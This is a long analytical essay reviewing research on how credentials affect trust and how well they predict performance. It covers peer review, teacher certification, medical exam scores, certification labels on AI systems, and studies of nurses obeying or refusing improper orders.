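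Employers in the two studies also had different information. An employer hiring a local school leaver can meet him and may know his school, while one who finds a stranger's LinkedIn profile from another country has only the profile. If the stranger has little experience, the certificate may be a large part of that profile, which would explain why the learners with the poorest prospects seemed to gain most. A certificate in a skill such as database queries is also more directly related to the job than a diploma that covers all of high school.

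However, one difference between the credentials should, on its own, have made the diploma's effect larger. Most American adults finish high school, so lacking a diploma is a bad sign, while hardly anyone would hold the lack of a Coursera certificate against an applicant.

### One manuscript under two names

Academic journals ask other researchers to judge a manuscript before publishing it. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that eminent scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little, which he called the Matthew effect, after a parable in the Gospel of Matthew. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Nobel and novice* with a real paper that two of them had written. One was Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and the other was his former doctoral student Sabiou Inoua. The team submitted the paper to the *Journal of Behavioral and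 Experimental Finance*, as they explain in *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers' Willingness to Review*.

They then invited some 3,300 researchers to review it, according to the news report *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*. The text was always the same, but some researchers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name. Researchers were more likely to agree to review the paper when they saw Smith's name. Of those who reviewed it as Smith's work, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's.

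A difference of 42 percentage points is very large, but not all of it is due to a credential. Besides the Nobel prize, Smith had more than 54,000 citations, while Inoua had 42. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the prize from that of Smith's reputation and track record. An experiment that compared two unknown authors, one with a doctorate and one without, would come closer to isolating the effect of a credential, and would probably find a much smaller difference.

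The team also used only one manuscript, and reviewers who saw no name were evenly divided on it. Opinion on such a paper has the most room to shift in either direction. A reviewer who finds a fatal error has less reason to care who wrote the paper.

Reviewers could defend some of this behaviour, because they seldom have time to check every step and a distinguished author is less likely to have made a mistake in the steps they skip. But the editor usually knows who wrote the paper and wants the reviewer's opinion as separate evidence. The name counts twice if the reviewer and the editor both give credit for it.

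The figure for the anonymous paper is closer to Inoua's than to Smith's, which makes sense because an anonymous paper is much more likely to come from an ordinary researcher than from a laureate. It is less obvious why the paper did worse with Inoua's name than with no name. Perhaps reviewers of the anonymous paper allowed for the chance that its author was eminent, and seeing an unfamiliar name removed that chance.

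### The Dr Fox lecture

The most famous demonstration that titles impress people is much weaker evidence than the peer review experiment. In 1973 Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired a distinguished-looking actor, called him Dr Fox and invented an impressive biography for him. As Armstrong (1980) describes it, he lectured for an hour on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about, and then took questions for half an hour. The talk consisted of double talk, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. He gave it three times, to a total of 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said it was clear and stimulating, and none realised it was nonsense.

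Everyone in the audience was given the speaker's biography, so nobody knows what they would have thought of the same lecture without it. Writers have used the story to show how much a title can help a fraud, but the audience may have liked the speaker's delivery or jokes, or rated him kindly, as people often do after a talk. To measure the biography's effect, Naftulin and colleagues would have needed to compare these ratings with those of a second audience, chosen at random, that heard the same lecture from a speaker with no stated qualifications.

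A third audience should have heard a sensible lecture from the same man with the same biography. Without that comparison, nobody knows whether the listeners would have rated a good talk higher than the nonsense. Few of them would have known any game theory. If they could not tell a good talk from a bad one, the lecture gave them almost no task-specific evidence, and they would have been as easy to fool without any biography.

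Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly drew a conclusion about the speaker's manner more than his title. They claimed that an expressive lecturer could seduce students into believing they had learned something significant from a talk without content. A later replication, *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, rejected even that claim. The lecture is of historical interest. It shows that 55 educated people can listen politely to a talk without content, but it doesn't measure how much a credential adds.

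### Medical credentials on social media

Social media profiles work better for experiments because a researcher can add or delete "MD" and change nothing else. Jalbert, Harris and Williams (2025), in *Who is perceived to be an expert on COVID-19 vaccines*, ran four experiments of this kind. Participants saw Twitter profiles with or without biomedical credentials and rated each user's expertise on COVID-19 vaccination. The credentials consistently raised these ratings, and the effect was large.

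The effect was also large among unvaccinated, vaccine-hesitant and conservative participants, who all rated the users with credentials as more expert. Vaccinated and liberal participants sometimes responded more strongly, but these differences were much smaller than the effect of the credentials. People who reject official advice on vaccines therefore don't seem to reject medical qualifications as a sign of expertise, and this gives a doctor who opposes vaccines some of the same advantage as one who recommends them. *Perceived experts are prevalent and influential within an antivaccine community on Twitter*, an observational study of conversations in April 2021, found that the community included many perceived experts and that they had considerable influence. It warns that campaigns to increase trust in science could backfire if people then defer to these perceived experts.

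The main weakness of the profile experiments is that the researchers asked participants about expertise, which a medical degree is supposed to certify, when participants had little more than a profile to go on. Someone can agree that a stranger with a medical degree is an expert without believing what she says.

The effect is smaller when researchers ask about belief. Simmonds, Ransom and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing*, reviewed 25 studies of health information on social media. Most of the experiments changed only the source's name, picture, credentials or logo and kept the message the same. Across 16 comparisons from 10 papers, a message from an expert was more persuasive by 0.20 standard deviations. At that size, if one person sees the expert's version and another sees the ordinary user's, the first will be more persuaded about 56%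 of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The true average could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.39 standard deviations.

The effect also varies widely around the average. Simmonds and colleagues attribute about 95% of the variation in results to real differences between studies rather than chance, and their estimates imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.36. If those effects follow a bell curve, an expert source would be less persuasive than an ordinary user in nearly three out of ten settings.

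In some experiments, the person with the credential did worse than the person without it. Heiss and colleagues showed 956 Americans a TikTok video about depression and suicide, in which the speaker was either a clinical psychologist in smart clothes or someone dressed casually in a bedroom. Viewers found the psychologist less credible, but the clothes and setting changed along with the credential, so the credential may not have caused the difference. In an experiment by Walther and colleagues, an adviser with expertise did better than an ordinary user when he recommended an HIV test that people could get immediately, but worse when he recommended a testing app that was not available. Lee and Sundar found that a doctor's tweets were more persuasive than an ordinary user's if the account had many followers, and less persuasive if it had few. Their experiment had only 63 participants, and two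 other experiments that used the number of likes instead of followers found nothing similar.

If these reversals are real, the credential seems to raise the standard that people apply to everything else about the source. Useless advice from a stranger is unsurprising, but from a doctor it suggests that something is wrong with the doctor, or that he isn't really a doctor. In the worked example, one mistake nearly cancelled the effect of the licence, but it could not make people rate the pharmacist lower than an unlicensed person who had made the same mistake. That would happen only if the mistake also cast doubt on the credential or the holder's honesty.

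Credentials affect what people do even less than what they believe. *Medical Expert Endorsement Fails to Reduce Vaccine Hesitancy in U.K. Residents* (Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered experiment that found no effect. Credentials seem to have just as little effect on whether people share posts. Of the 17 comparisons that Simmonds and colleagues collected, seven found that people shared experts' posts more, four found less sharing, and six found no difference. Most of these comparisons used real posts, which differ in much more than the author's credentials. Researchers in two of the studies described the experts' posts as badly designed, too technical or dull.

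We would expect some of this decline even from a rational person. In the worked example, the licence made an answer 17 percentage points more believable to a patient with no opinion about the two medicines. If she had already been 95% sure that they were safe together, a "yes" would have raised her confidence to 99.3% from a licensed pharmacist and to 97.9% from an unlicensed man, so the licence would have added less than two points. She could think the pharmacist far more expert and still end up almost equally confident after hearing either of them. The same may apply to experiments about vaccines, because most people had heard a good deal about vaccines before taking part.

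### Certification labels on AI products

A label can serve as a credential for an AI system by certifying that it has met some standard. In early experimental work on such labels, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) found that people wanted them more for high-stakes uses, such as screening job applicants, than for low-stakes ones, such as recommending music. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) used the 2023 study's scenarios in three experiments on how labels affect trust.

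The first study had 128 participants, mostly young and living in Germany, recruited through social media and direct messages. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Half of them also saw a label for trustworthy AI with an explanation of what it meant. On seven-point scales, the label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points. It raised agreement with statements about the system's goodwill and integrity, such as that MyJob cared about the applicant's well-being, by a similar 0.84 points. The intention to use the system rose by 1.10 points.

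The second experiment, with 232 participants, repeated the first and added a fuller label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The fuller label increased trust more than the simple one did. But the simple label raised trust in competence by 2.06 points, more than twice as much as in the first experiment, even though the fictional system was the same and the participants were similar. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference, and de Almeida and colleagues don't offer another explanation. Their results are good evidence that a label raises trust, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

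The third experiment had 846 participants in Britain, chosen to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each person rated two systems. Some read that the first had the fuller label and the second had not received one, while others read that neither had one. Trust in the first system's competence averaged 5.06 with the label and 4.27 without it, and intention to use it averaged 4.04 and 3.40. The effects were about the same for job and university applications as for music and television recommendations. This is consistent with Scharowski and colleagues, because people may want a label more when the stakes are high and still respond to it the same way once they see it.

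Labelling the first system also lowered trust in the second. People who had seen a labelled system rated the unlabelled one's competence at 3.92, against 4.21 from people who had not, and they were less inclined to use it. They also rated its goodwill and integrity lower, but these differences were smaller and could be due to chance. When someone compares a labelled system with an unlabelled one, about a quarter of the difference in trust in competence comes from lower trust in the unlabelled one.

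De Almeida and colleagues interpret this as a contrast effect, in which a product looks worse beside a better one. It could also be a reasonable inference. Everyone in the experiment knew that such labels existed, but participants who had seen a labeled system had more reason to think that a good system could get the label, and so to wonder why the other hadn't. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. If it is contrast, a small company that can't afford certification loses trust for no good reason, whereas if it is inference, the loss is justified only where most good systems apply for the label.

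All four systems were fictional, so participants could not try them, and saying they would use one committed them to nothing. Participants also read that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI, which came close to giving them the answer when the researchers then asked how much they trusted it. Nobody compared the label with the performance of a real system, a comparison that a later section discusses.

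### Why some effects are large and others small

Credentials seem to matter most when people have little else to go on. The large effects on ratings of expertise and trust came from people who had seen only a bare profile or a paragraph about an imaginary product, while the negligible effect on pay came from employers who could watch the holder at work. Huber and colleagues' reviewers don't fit this pattern, since they had the whole manuscript and the name still made a difference of 42 percentage points.

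The effect of a credential may depend more on how easily the recipient can judge the work than on how much of it she can see. An employer soon finds out whether a shop assistant can work the till, and that soon outweighs any credential. A reviewer can read every word of an economics paper and still be unsure whether it is important, and competent reviewers often disagree, so the author's name has more influence. This explanation is still a guess, because no study here varied how hard the work was to judge while keeping the credential the same. An experiment could test it by sending reviewers two papers under each name, one with a checkable proof and one with a contestable argument.

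A credential's effect also depends on whether people notice it. An experimenter can make sure that participants do, whereas someone scrolling through a feed may never read the line under the name. Simmonds and colleagues suggest inattention and doubt about the credentials as reasons for the small effects on social media. De Almeida and colleagues' participants learned who had awarded the label and on what grounds. The original verification badge on X, formerly Twitter, gives readers much less assurance. It used to mean that the company had confirmed who a notable person or organisation was, but since 2022 anyone with a confirmed phone number has been able to buy one.

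## How well do credentials predict performance, and when does observed work replace them?

How strongly people respond to a credential may not match how well it predicts performance. To measure how well it predicts, researchers have to compare the later work of people who did well on the credential's test with that of people who did badly or never took it. The best evidence comes from medicine and teaching, because hospitals and schools record results for hundreds of thousands of patients and pupils.

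### Examination scores and supervisors' ratings

American doctors who specialise in internal medicine first spend several years in residency, which is supervised hospital work. During residency, supervisors rate them on scales called milestones, which cover areas from medical knowledge to professionalism. They can then take a certification examination set by the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM). Each new specialist therefore has an examination score and a rating from people who have watched them treat patients, and the two can be compared as guides to performance.

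Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, found the opposite. They followed 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who look after inpatients, through 455,120 hospitalisations of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. They compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for the patients' characteristics and the doctors' experience.

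Patients whose doctor scored in the top quarter were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients whose doctor scored in the bottom quarter, and 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within seven days of leaving. Since 3.5% of all patients died in the first week, the difference in mortality is about three deaths per 1,000 hospitalisations. At 30 days the relative difference was only 3.5%, but more patients had died by then, so it is still about three deaths per 1,000. High scorers therefore don't seem to have merely postponed deaths by a week or two, although the 30-day estimate is too uncertain to rule that out.

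The supervisors' ratings predicted none of these outcomes. Patients of highly rated doctors died slightly more often in the first week than patients of low-rated doctors, but the data are compatible with anything from a 5.2% lower death rate to a 10.6% higher one. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) reports the same result for the rating of medical knowledge alone, which was meant to measure the same thing as the examination.

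Perhaps a supervisor on a ward sees a whole team's work and can't easily tell which part was the trainee's. Prejudice also distorts ratings. HealthDay's *Milestone Rating System Improved Residency Knowledge Ratings Bias* describes a bias of 0.26 standard deviations against Black residents born in the United States, which persisted after hospitals adopted the milestone scales, though at a lower level.

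*Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* found that supervisors' ratings of professionalism and communication predicted how patients later described their doctor's behavior. *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings* reports that ratings from training also predicted the outcomes of surgeons' first patients, but Kendrick and colleagues found no link between general surgeons' ratings and complications. Supervisors may be good judges of what they can see for themselves, such as how a doctor talks to patients, but poor judges of whether a diagnosis was the best one available.

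Gray works for ABIM, which has an interest in showing that its examination matters. The study is also observational. It didn't assign patients to doctors at random, and high scorers may have trained in better programmes, so their scores may reflect good training as well as knowledge. But these doubts apply equally to the ratings, which predicted nothing, so they don't explain why the examination did better.

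### Predicting on average and telling people apart

A difference of three deaths per 1,000 hospitalisations is large for a country's health service but of very little use to an individual patient, since more than 96 in 100 patients survive the first week with either kind of doctor. Gray and colleagues' results are also evidence that the score predicts performance, but patients see only the certificate, and the issuer discards most of the information in the score by reducing it to a pass.

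A credential predicts performance on average if its holders, as a group, do better than people without it. It distinguishes between individuals only if the gap between the groups is large compared with the differences within each group. In New York City, certified teachers did no better as a group than uncertified teachers, and any gap between the groups was small compared with the differences within them.

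New York City hired more than 50,000 teachers from the 1999–2000 school year to 2004–2005. About 46% had a regular certificate and 34% had none. Most of the rest came through alternative programmes, which put people in charge of a class while they were still studying to teach. *What does certification tell us about teacher effectiveness?* (Kane, Rockoff and Staiger, 2008) compared the test results of these teachers' pupils in grades four to eight.

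Kane and colleagues found almost no difference in maths scores between pupils of certified and uncertified teachers after allowing for the pupils' earlier scores and backgrounds. Before that adjustment, pupils of uncertified teachers scored 0.13 standard deviations lower, but these teachers tended to work in schools where pupils were already behind. The largest remaining gap between certified teachers and any other group was about 0.03 standard deviations, for teachers recruited from abroad.

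Individual teachers differed much more than certification groups did. Kane and colleagues estimated that the best quarter of elementary school maths teachers raised their pupils' scores by 0.33 standard deviations more than the worst quarter did. The average gap between certified teachers and those recruited from abroad was 0.03, while the spread among individual teachers was 0.13. If a principal knew nothing else about one teacher from each group, the certified one would be the better teacher about 56% of the time. Between a certified and an uncertified teacher, the figure would be about 50%.

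This result covers only teachers the city hired. If principals accepted any certified applicant but took uncertified ones only when they were impressive in some other way, the two groups could perform equally well even if certification predicted performance among applicants in general. New York's principals were probably not that selective about uncertified applicants, because 60% of the teachers they hired in 1999–2000 were uncertified.

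Selecting teachers more strictly on academic grounds did not help much either. The largest alternative programme, the Teaching Fellows, accepted fewer than 15% of its applicants, and its recruits had attended more selective colleges than certified teachers. They were no better than certified teachers at raising maths scores and very slightly worse at raising reading scores. Among the fellows, neither college grades nor the selectivity of their college predicted how much their pupils learned.

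A regular certificate mostly shows that its holder has completed a course of study. The National Board for Professional Teaching Standards instead assesses experienced teachers on videos of their lessons and on written work. In *National Board Certification and Teacher Effectiveness*, Cantrell, Fullerton and colleagues tested this assessment in Los Angeles by randomly assigning classes to applicants and comparison teachers. Pupils of highly rated applicants did better than pupils of poorly rated ones. A credential based on samples of work therefore predicted how well pupils did, which a credential based on coursework did not, although the two studies covered different cities and teachers at different career stages.

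### How fast employers learn

Kane and colleagues concluded that schools should judge teachers by their performance in their first two years in the classroom. Class results are a noisy measure of that performance because a class can do well or badly for reasons unrelated to the teacher. In their figures for elementary maths, lasting differences between teachers account for about 38% of the variance in single-class results. If a new teacher's class does 0.20 standard deviations better than expected, the best estimate of her own contribution is about 0.08, or about 0.11 if her second class does equally well.

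Most employers have no such figures, and researchers cannot see what employers believe about their workers. Altonji and Pierret (2001), in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, inferred those beliefs from pay. This required a fact about workers that researchers knew and employers did not, so they used scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a test of general skills that participants in a long-running American survey had taken when young.

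A firm hiring a young man knows how long he stayed in school but not his test score. People with more schooling tend to have higher scores, so the firm pays them more, partly for ability that only some of them have. As it watches them work, it raises the pay of the able ones and holds back the others, whatever their schooling. In an equation that contains both facts, schooling should therefore count for less as workers gain experience, and the test score should count for more:

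log pay after t years = b_t × schooling + c_t × test score + effect of experience

b_t = b_0 − θ_t × g × k

c_t = c_0 + θ_t × g

Here θ_t is the share of workers' initially unknown productivity that employers have discovered after t years. It starts at 0 and can rise to 1. The parameter g is how strongly the test score predicts what employers did not know at first, and k is how much the score rises with each extra year of schooling. As θ_t grows, weight shifts from schooling to the test score, because employers had been crediting schooling for productivity that the score predicts.

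When the equation omits the test score, the effect of schooling on pay should stay the same however much employers learn about individual workers. If employers were right about graduates on average, some graduates will turn out better than expected and others worse, but the average pay of graduates will not change. A lasting pay gap between graduates and others therefore does not prove that employers still judge individuals by their degrees.

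Altonji and Pierret tested this on 2,976 young men and found roughly the predicted pattern. When they held the weight of the test score constant, the effect of schooling on pay hardly changed over ten years. When they let that weight change with experience, an extra year of schooling raised pay by about 8.6% at the start of a career and 6.1% ten years later. A test score one standard deviation higher made no difference at the start but raised pay by about 7.2% after ten years. Similarly, an older sibling's pay had no relation to a worker's pay at the start but a substantial one after ten years, presumably because siblings have similar abilities and employers gradually discovered them.

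The fall in the effect of schooling was barely statistically significant. Another possible explanation is that the workers themselves changed. Firms may give abler workers more training, for instance, which would make the test score matter more over time even if employers had known everything about them from the start. Altonji and Pierret reply that better-educated workers also tend to get more training, so the effect of schooling should have risen too. It could still have fallen if what people learn at school goes out of date.

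Kahn and Lange (2011), in *Employer Learning, Productivity and the Earnings Distribution*, built a model in which firms can learn about workers' productivity and that productivity can also change. A record of past performance keeps its value if skill is fixed but loses value with age if skill changes, though usually less than an even older credential does.

In 2007, the economist Fabian Lange extended the employer-learning test to measure how quickly employers learn, and estimated that their initial errors about workers fall by half within three years. His model, described in the lecture slides *Lange Speed of Employer Learning* (2023), assumes that the relevant characteristics follow a joint normal distribution. If each year of work is equally informative, the share of the initial error left after t years is 1/(1 + t/3). That share takes nine years to fall to a quarter and 27 years to fall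 to a tenth, so employers can remain slightly wrong about someone for most of a career.

The speed at which employers learn how able their workers are limits how much a degree can be worth purely as a signal in Spence's sense. A student who gets a degree only to look able earns higher pay for a few years, until employers find out how able they really are. Lange calculated that, under a wide range of assumptions, signalling accounts for less than a quarter of what people gain from schooling.

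A new employer doesn't automatically know what the previous one learned about a worker. Lisa Kahn estimated that outside firms correct their errors about a worker only about a third as much as the worker's employer does over the same period. So when someone changes jobs, their credential regains some of the importance it had lost.

### Licences beside reviews

Online marketplaces publish reviews from past customers so that strangers can see a professional's track record. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020) studied a platform where people hire professionals to work on their homes. Customers could see each professional's price and reviews, and the licence once the platform had verified it. Some licences appeared only after the professional had joined, so Farronato and colleagues could compare customers' choices before and after the licence was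 visible. Customers responded more to reviews and prices than to licences, and a separate survey of consumers had the same result.

Reviews may have replaced the licence as evidence. But customers may also have assumed that the platform listed only licensed people, and so learned nothing new from seeing a licence.

Farronato and colleagues also compared states and occupations with stricter and looser licensing rules. Stricter rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but customers were no more satisfied. This is evidence against strict licensing for work that customers can judge, such as painting a wall. It is weaker evidence about electrical work, because a customer may be satisfied with a new socket without knowing that the wiring behind it is dangerous.

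### Certified AI systems before and after use

Participants in de Almeida and colleagues' experiments judged AI systems they could not try. In a study presented in 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, Wischnewski and colleagues asked 644 people to use an AI system that identified bacterial infestations. Only some participants learned that the system was certified. In both groups, it was reliable for some people and made many mistakes for others.

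Before people had used the system, the certificate raised their trust in it and slightly lowered their vigilance, meaning how alert they were to possible errors. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the study, gives average trust as 3.53 with the certificate and 3.19 without it, and vigilance as 3.67 with it and 3.87 without. After use, the certificate no longer directly affected either, and the system's reliability was the strongest predictor of both.

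An employer takes years to let observed work replace credentials, while Wischnewski and colleagues' participants did so within one study. Their judgment was much easier because they watched the system do a single narrow task, whereas an employer has to judge a person across everything a job involves. Their experience also gave them evidence about that exact task, and a general certificate can add little to that.

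When the system was unreliable, the certificate still affected trust indirectly. People who had been told the system was certified felt a larger gap between what they expected and what they got, and this disappointment made their trust fall more sharply.

Trust in the certified system fell more sharply, but people may still have trusted it at least as much as an uncertified system that failed just as often, because it started 0.34 points higher. As with the licensed pharmacist who makes a mistake, disappointment could leave the certified system less trusted only if people also came to distrust the certificate or the company displaying it. A company that certifies an unreliable system therefore gains some trust among people who haven't used it, but risks losing more than that among people who have.

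Users of the unreliable system also followed its correct advice more often if it was certified. The measure, relative AI reliance, is usually how often people who first gave a wrong answer switched to the system's right one. Users who have seen a system fail may ignore it even when it is right, and the certificate seems to have made this less common.

However, someone who accepted every answer without thinking would get a perfect score on this measure. To tell whether the certificate improved people's judgement, we would also need to know how often they kept their own correct answer when the system was wrong. If they gave it up more often with the certificate, they had only become more obedient.

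The certificate helped only where the system was weak, which makes some sense. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes an earlier proposal that labels can raise trust in a system that seems less than trustworthy, but add nothing past a "tipping point" where it already seems trustworthy enough. The paper also mentions two studies in which labels had no effect on trust.

### When observed work cannot take over

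Employers and users can learn from experience because they see much of the work, soon find out how it turned out, and can judge its quality. A hospital patient usually has none of these advantages.

Even a hospital administrator with complete records would struggle to distinguish doctors by their death rates. Doctors in Gray and colleagues' data averaged 66 hospitalisations each, of which only two or three would have ended in death within a week. A doctor would have to treat about 17,000 patients before a difference of three deaths per 1,000 was twice as large as the usual chance variation in her death rate. Gray and colleagues could detect that difference only because they pooled data on thousands of doctors. For outcomes this rare, the examination score remains useful throughout a doctor's career, because her own record never becomes long enough to replace it.

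For rare tasks, too, a credential can provide task-specific evidence that ordinary experience does not. A pilot may land safely for thirty years without losing an engine, and those landings are little evidence of how she would cope if she did. A simulator exam can test every pilot on engine failure, which most of them will never face in flight.

Evidence of performance can also come too late to help someone choose an adviser. Someone who saves for retirement on an adviser's recommendation may learn only after decades whether it was good, and even then may not know how much was luck. It is understandable, then, that credentials still matter to people who have used automated investment services. In survey data from Todd and Seay (2020), cited in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, about 71% of these investors said that professional designations were very important when looking for a financial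 adviser, though they may choose differently in practice.

Errors that the recipient cannot see are more dangerous, because she may think she is learning. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports an experiment in which an AI system stated its confidence in each prediction. Even after using the system, only 26% of participants with an overconfident version noticed the problem, as did 29% of those with an underconfident version. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, yet people with the overconfident system relied on it wrongly 41% of the time, compared with 28% for people whose system stated its confidence accurately.

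Fluent writing can hide errors in the same way. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a trial of *CoSLR*, an AI system that helps people review research literature. After a short session, 22 of the 63 users said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checks. Users also rated the system as easy to use, which they could judge for themselves, but they could not know whether a summary was faithful to the research without reading the original work. Non-researchers were somewhat more likely than researchers to accept the output unchecked (43.5% against 30.0%), but with so few people the difference could be chance.

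In all these cases, the recipient can mistake answers that only looked right for successes. If a patient asks a chatbot about ten pairs of medicines and gets ten clear, plausible replies, those replies are no evidence that the chatbot is competent, because a wrong reply would have looked the same to her. She may still feel that she has seen enough to judge the chatbot and stop caring whether anyone has tested it, but a credential from a reliable issuer should count as much as it did before she asked.

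## What do a person's role and title lead others to expect about refusal?

A patient should expect a licensed pharmacist to say no sometimes, either because the pharmacist can't safely answer the question or because the request is improper.

The two refusals require different qualities. Declining a case beyond her ability requires the pharmacist to know the limits of her knowledge, and she can usually pass the question to someone else without offending anybody. Declining an improper request requires her to recognise that it is improper and then disappoint or defy the person who made it. A trainee may readily ask a colleague for help but be too timid to contradict a doctor, while a veteran may stand up to any doctor but never admit that a case is beyond her ability.

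### What professional codes promise

Professional codes commonly limit what experts may agree to do. In Britain, the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, tells them in *Good medical practice* to recognise and work within the limits of their competence. It also tells them to prescribe a treatment only if they know enough about the patient's health and are satisfied that the treatment meets the patient's needs, so a patient's insistence is not enough reason to prescribe it.

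American lawyers work under state rules that mostly follow the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. A lawyer who lacks the knowledge for a case must acquire it, bring in a colleague who has it, or turn the case down. She must not help a client do something she knows is criminal or fraudulent, even if she has the skill to do it. The National Society of Professional Engineers tells its members to accept only work for which their education or experience qualifies them, and to approve only documents that conform to the applicable standards. If someone overrules an engineer in a way that endangers life or property, she must notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

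A professional title carries a promise that its holder will refuse certain requests, but issuers test this much less than they test knowledge. A licensing body examines candidates' knowledge before licensing them, but it usually learns that a holder should have refused something only after harm has occurred and someone has complained.

### Passing a case on can matter as much as skill

In the worked example, an unlicensed man and a pharmacist with a sound licence both answered every drug question, and he got 29.5% wrong while she got 12.2% wrong. Suppose instead that he recognises three quarters of the questions he would get wrong and sends those patients elsewhere. He then gives wrong answers to about 7.4% of all the questions he is asked (0.295 × 0.25), a lower rate than the pharmacist's if she still answers everything. He would match her rate if he recognised only 59% of his would-be mistakes.

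| Who answers, and what they pass on | Wrong answers per question asked | Share of questions passed on | Chance that an answer given is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed, nothing | 0.295 | 0 | 0.295 |
| Licensed, nothing | 0.122 | 0 | 0.122 |
| Unlicensed, 3/4 of would-be mistakes | 0.074 | 0.221 | 0.095 |
| Unlicensed, the same plus 1/4 of would-be right answers | 0.074 | 0.398 | 0.122 |
| Unlicensed, 3/4 of all questions at random | 0.074 | 0.750 | 0.295 |
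| Licensed, 3/4 of would-be mistakes | 0.031 | 0.092 | 0.034 |

Refusing often does not by itself make someone's answers more reliable. A man who refuses three quarters of questions at random also gives few wrong answers, but the answers he does give are as unreliable as before. If the man is needlessly cautious and also refuses a quarter of the questions he would have got right, he turns away about 40% of the people who ask, and his answers are still no more reliable than the pharmacist's.

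The patient still needs answers to the questions he passes on. Those questions are probably harder than average, so the next person will make more mistakes on them than usual. Even so, passing them on produces fewer errors than going straight to a pharmacist who answers everything, as long as the next person gets fewer than about 22% of them wrong.

An examination that forces an answer does not measure any of this. On a multiple-choice paper with no penalty for mistakes, a candidate who has no idea should guess, and one who leaves a blank because she would ask a colleague loses marks to an equally ignorant candidate who guesses. An examiner could change that by deducting k marks for a wrong answer and nothing for a blank. A candidate who thinks she has a probability p of being right then expects to gain

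p − k(1 − p)

marks by answering, which is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). If a mistake costs three marks, she should answer only when she is more than 75% sure. Such a paper rewards people for knowing which of their answers to distrust. It still can't show whether they would admit their doubts at a busy counter, where a blank means telling a customer to come back tomorrow.

### A doctor's voice on the telephone

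In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published the best-known test of whether professionals refuse improper requests. A researcher telephoned 22 nurses on night duty on hospital wards. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, he introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department and asked the nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

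The nurses had several reasons to refuse. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules did not allow nurses to give medication on a telephone order. None of them had met Dr Smith, so they had only his word that he was a doctor. Yet 21 of the 22 went to give the drug, and only one asked who he was. The pills were harmless, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before any patient took one.

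Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses and asked what they would do. Thirty-one said they would not give the drug. According to JoVE's *Obedience*, several of the researchers also had not expected many nurses to comply.

The gap is less clear-cut than the comparison suggests. The people who answered the questionnaire worked at a different hospital, and nobody was hurrying them or likely to be angry with them. All 21 students among them said they would refuse, compared with ten of the 12 qualified nurses, so experience may have made people slightly more realistic, though the numbers are far too small to be sure. The telephoned nurses were also breaking a rule that their hospital had not enforced for years, and they said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed when a nurse refused.

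The experiment also cannot show that the title caused the obedience, because every caller used one. Leonard Bickman provided better evidence in 1974, when he found that people obeyed a man in a guard's uniform more than a civilian who made the same request, whether or not the guard stayed to watch. Simply Psychology reports that Bickman attributed this to the guard's apparent legitimacy.

When the researchers interviewed the nurses afterwards, about half of those who had complied said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. Their assumption had some basis, since doctors do sometimes exceed a label's maximum for good reasons. But they used the doctor's title to explain away evidence that should have made them doubt him, or at least ring someone else.

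Rank and Jacobson published a different result in 1977. They telephoned 18 nurses with an order for an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well. The caller used the name of a real doctor at the hospital, and the nurses were free to talk to colleagues. Only two of the 18 prepared to give it.

The fall from 21 in 22 to two in 18 is too large to blame on chance, but three things changed at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The doctor's name is the least likely explanation, because a familiar name should have made the order more believable, unless it also made the doctor easier to question. The other two changes both helped nurses recognise a bad order. A nurse who knows what too much Valium does can see that the order is dangerous, and one who isn't sure can ask. The two kinds of refusal are therefore less separate than they appear, and nurses who could pass their doubts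 to a colleague also seem to have been better at refusing an improper order.

For *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, Krackow and Blass (1995) sent 500 nurses questionnaires about the last time they had carried out or defied an order they thought might harm a patient. According to JoVE, those who had defied an order felt more personally responsible. They may have felt that way before they refused, or only described it that way later. Dr Smith's offer to sign the form would have weakened any such feeling, but Hofling's team did not ask about it.

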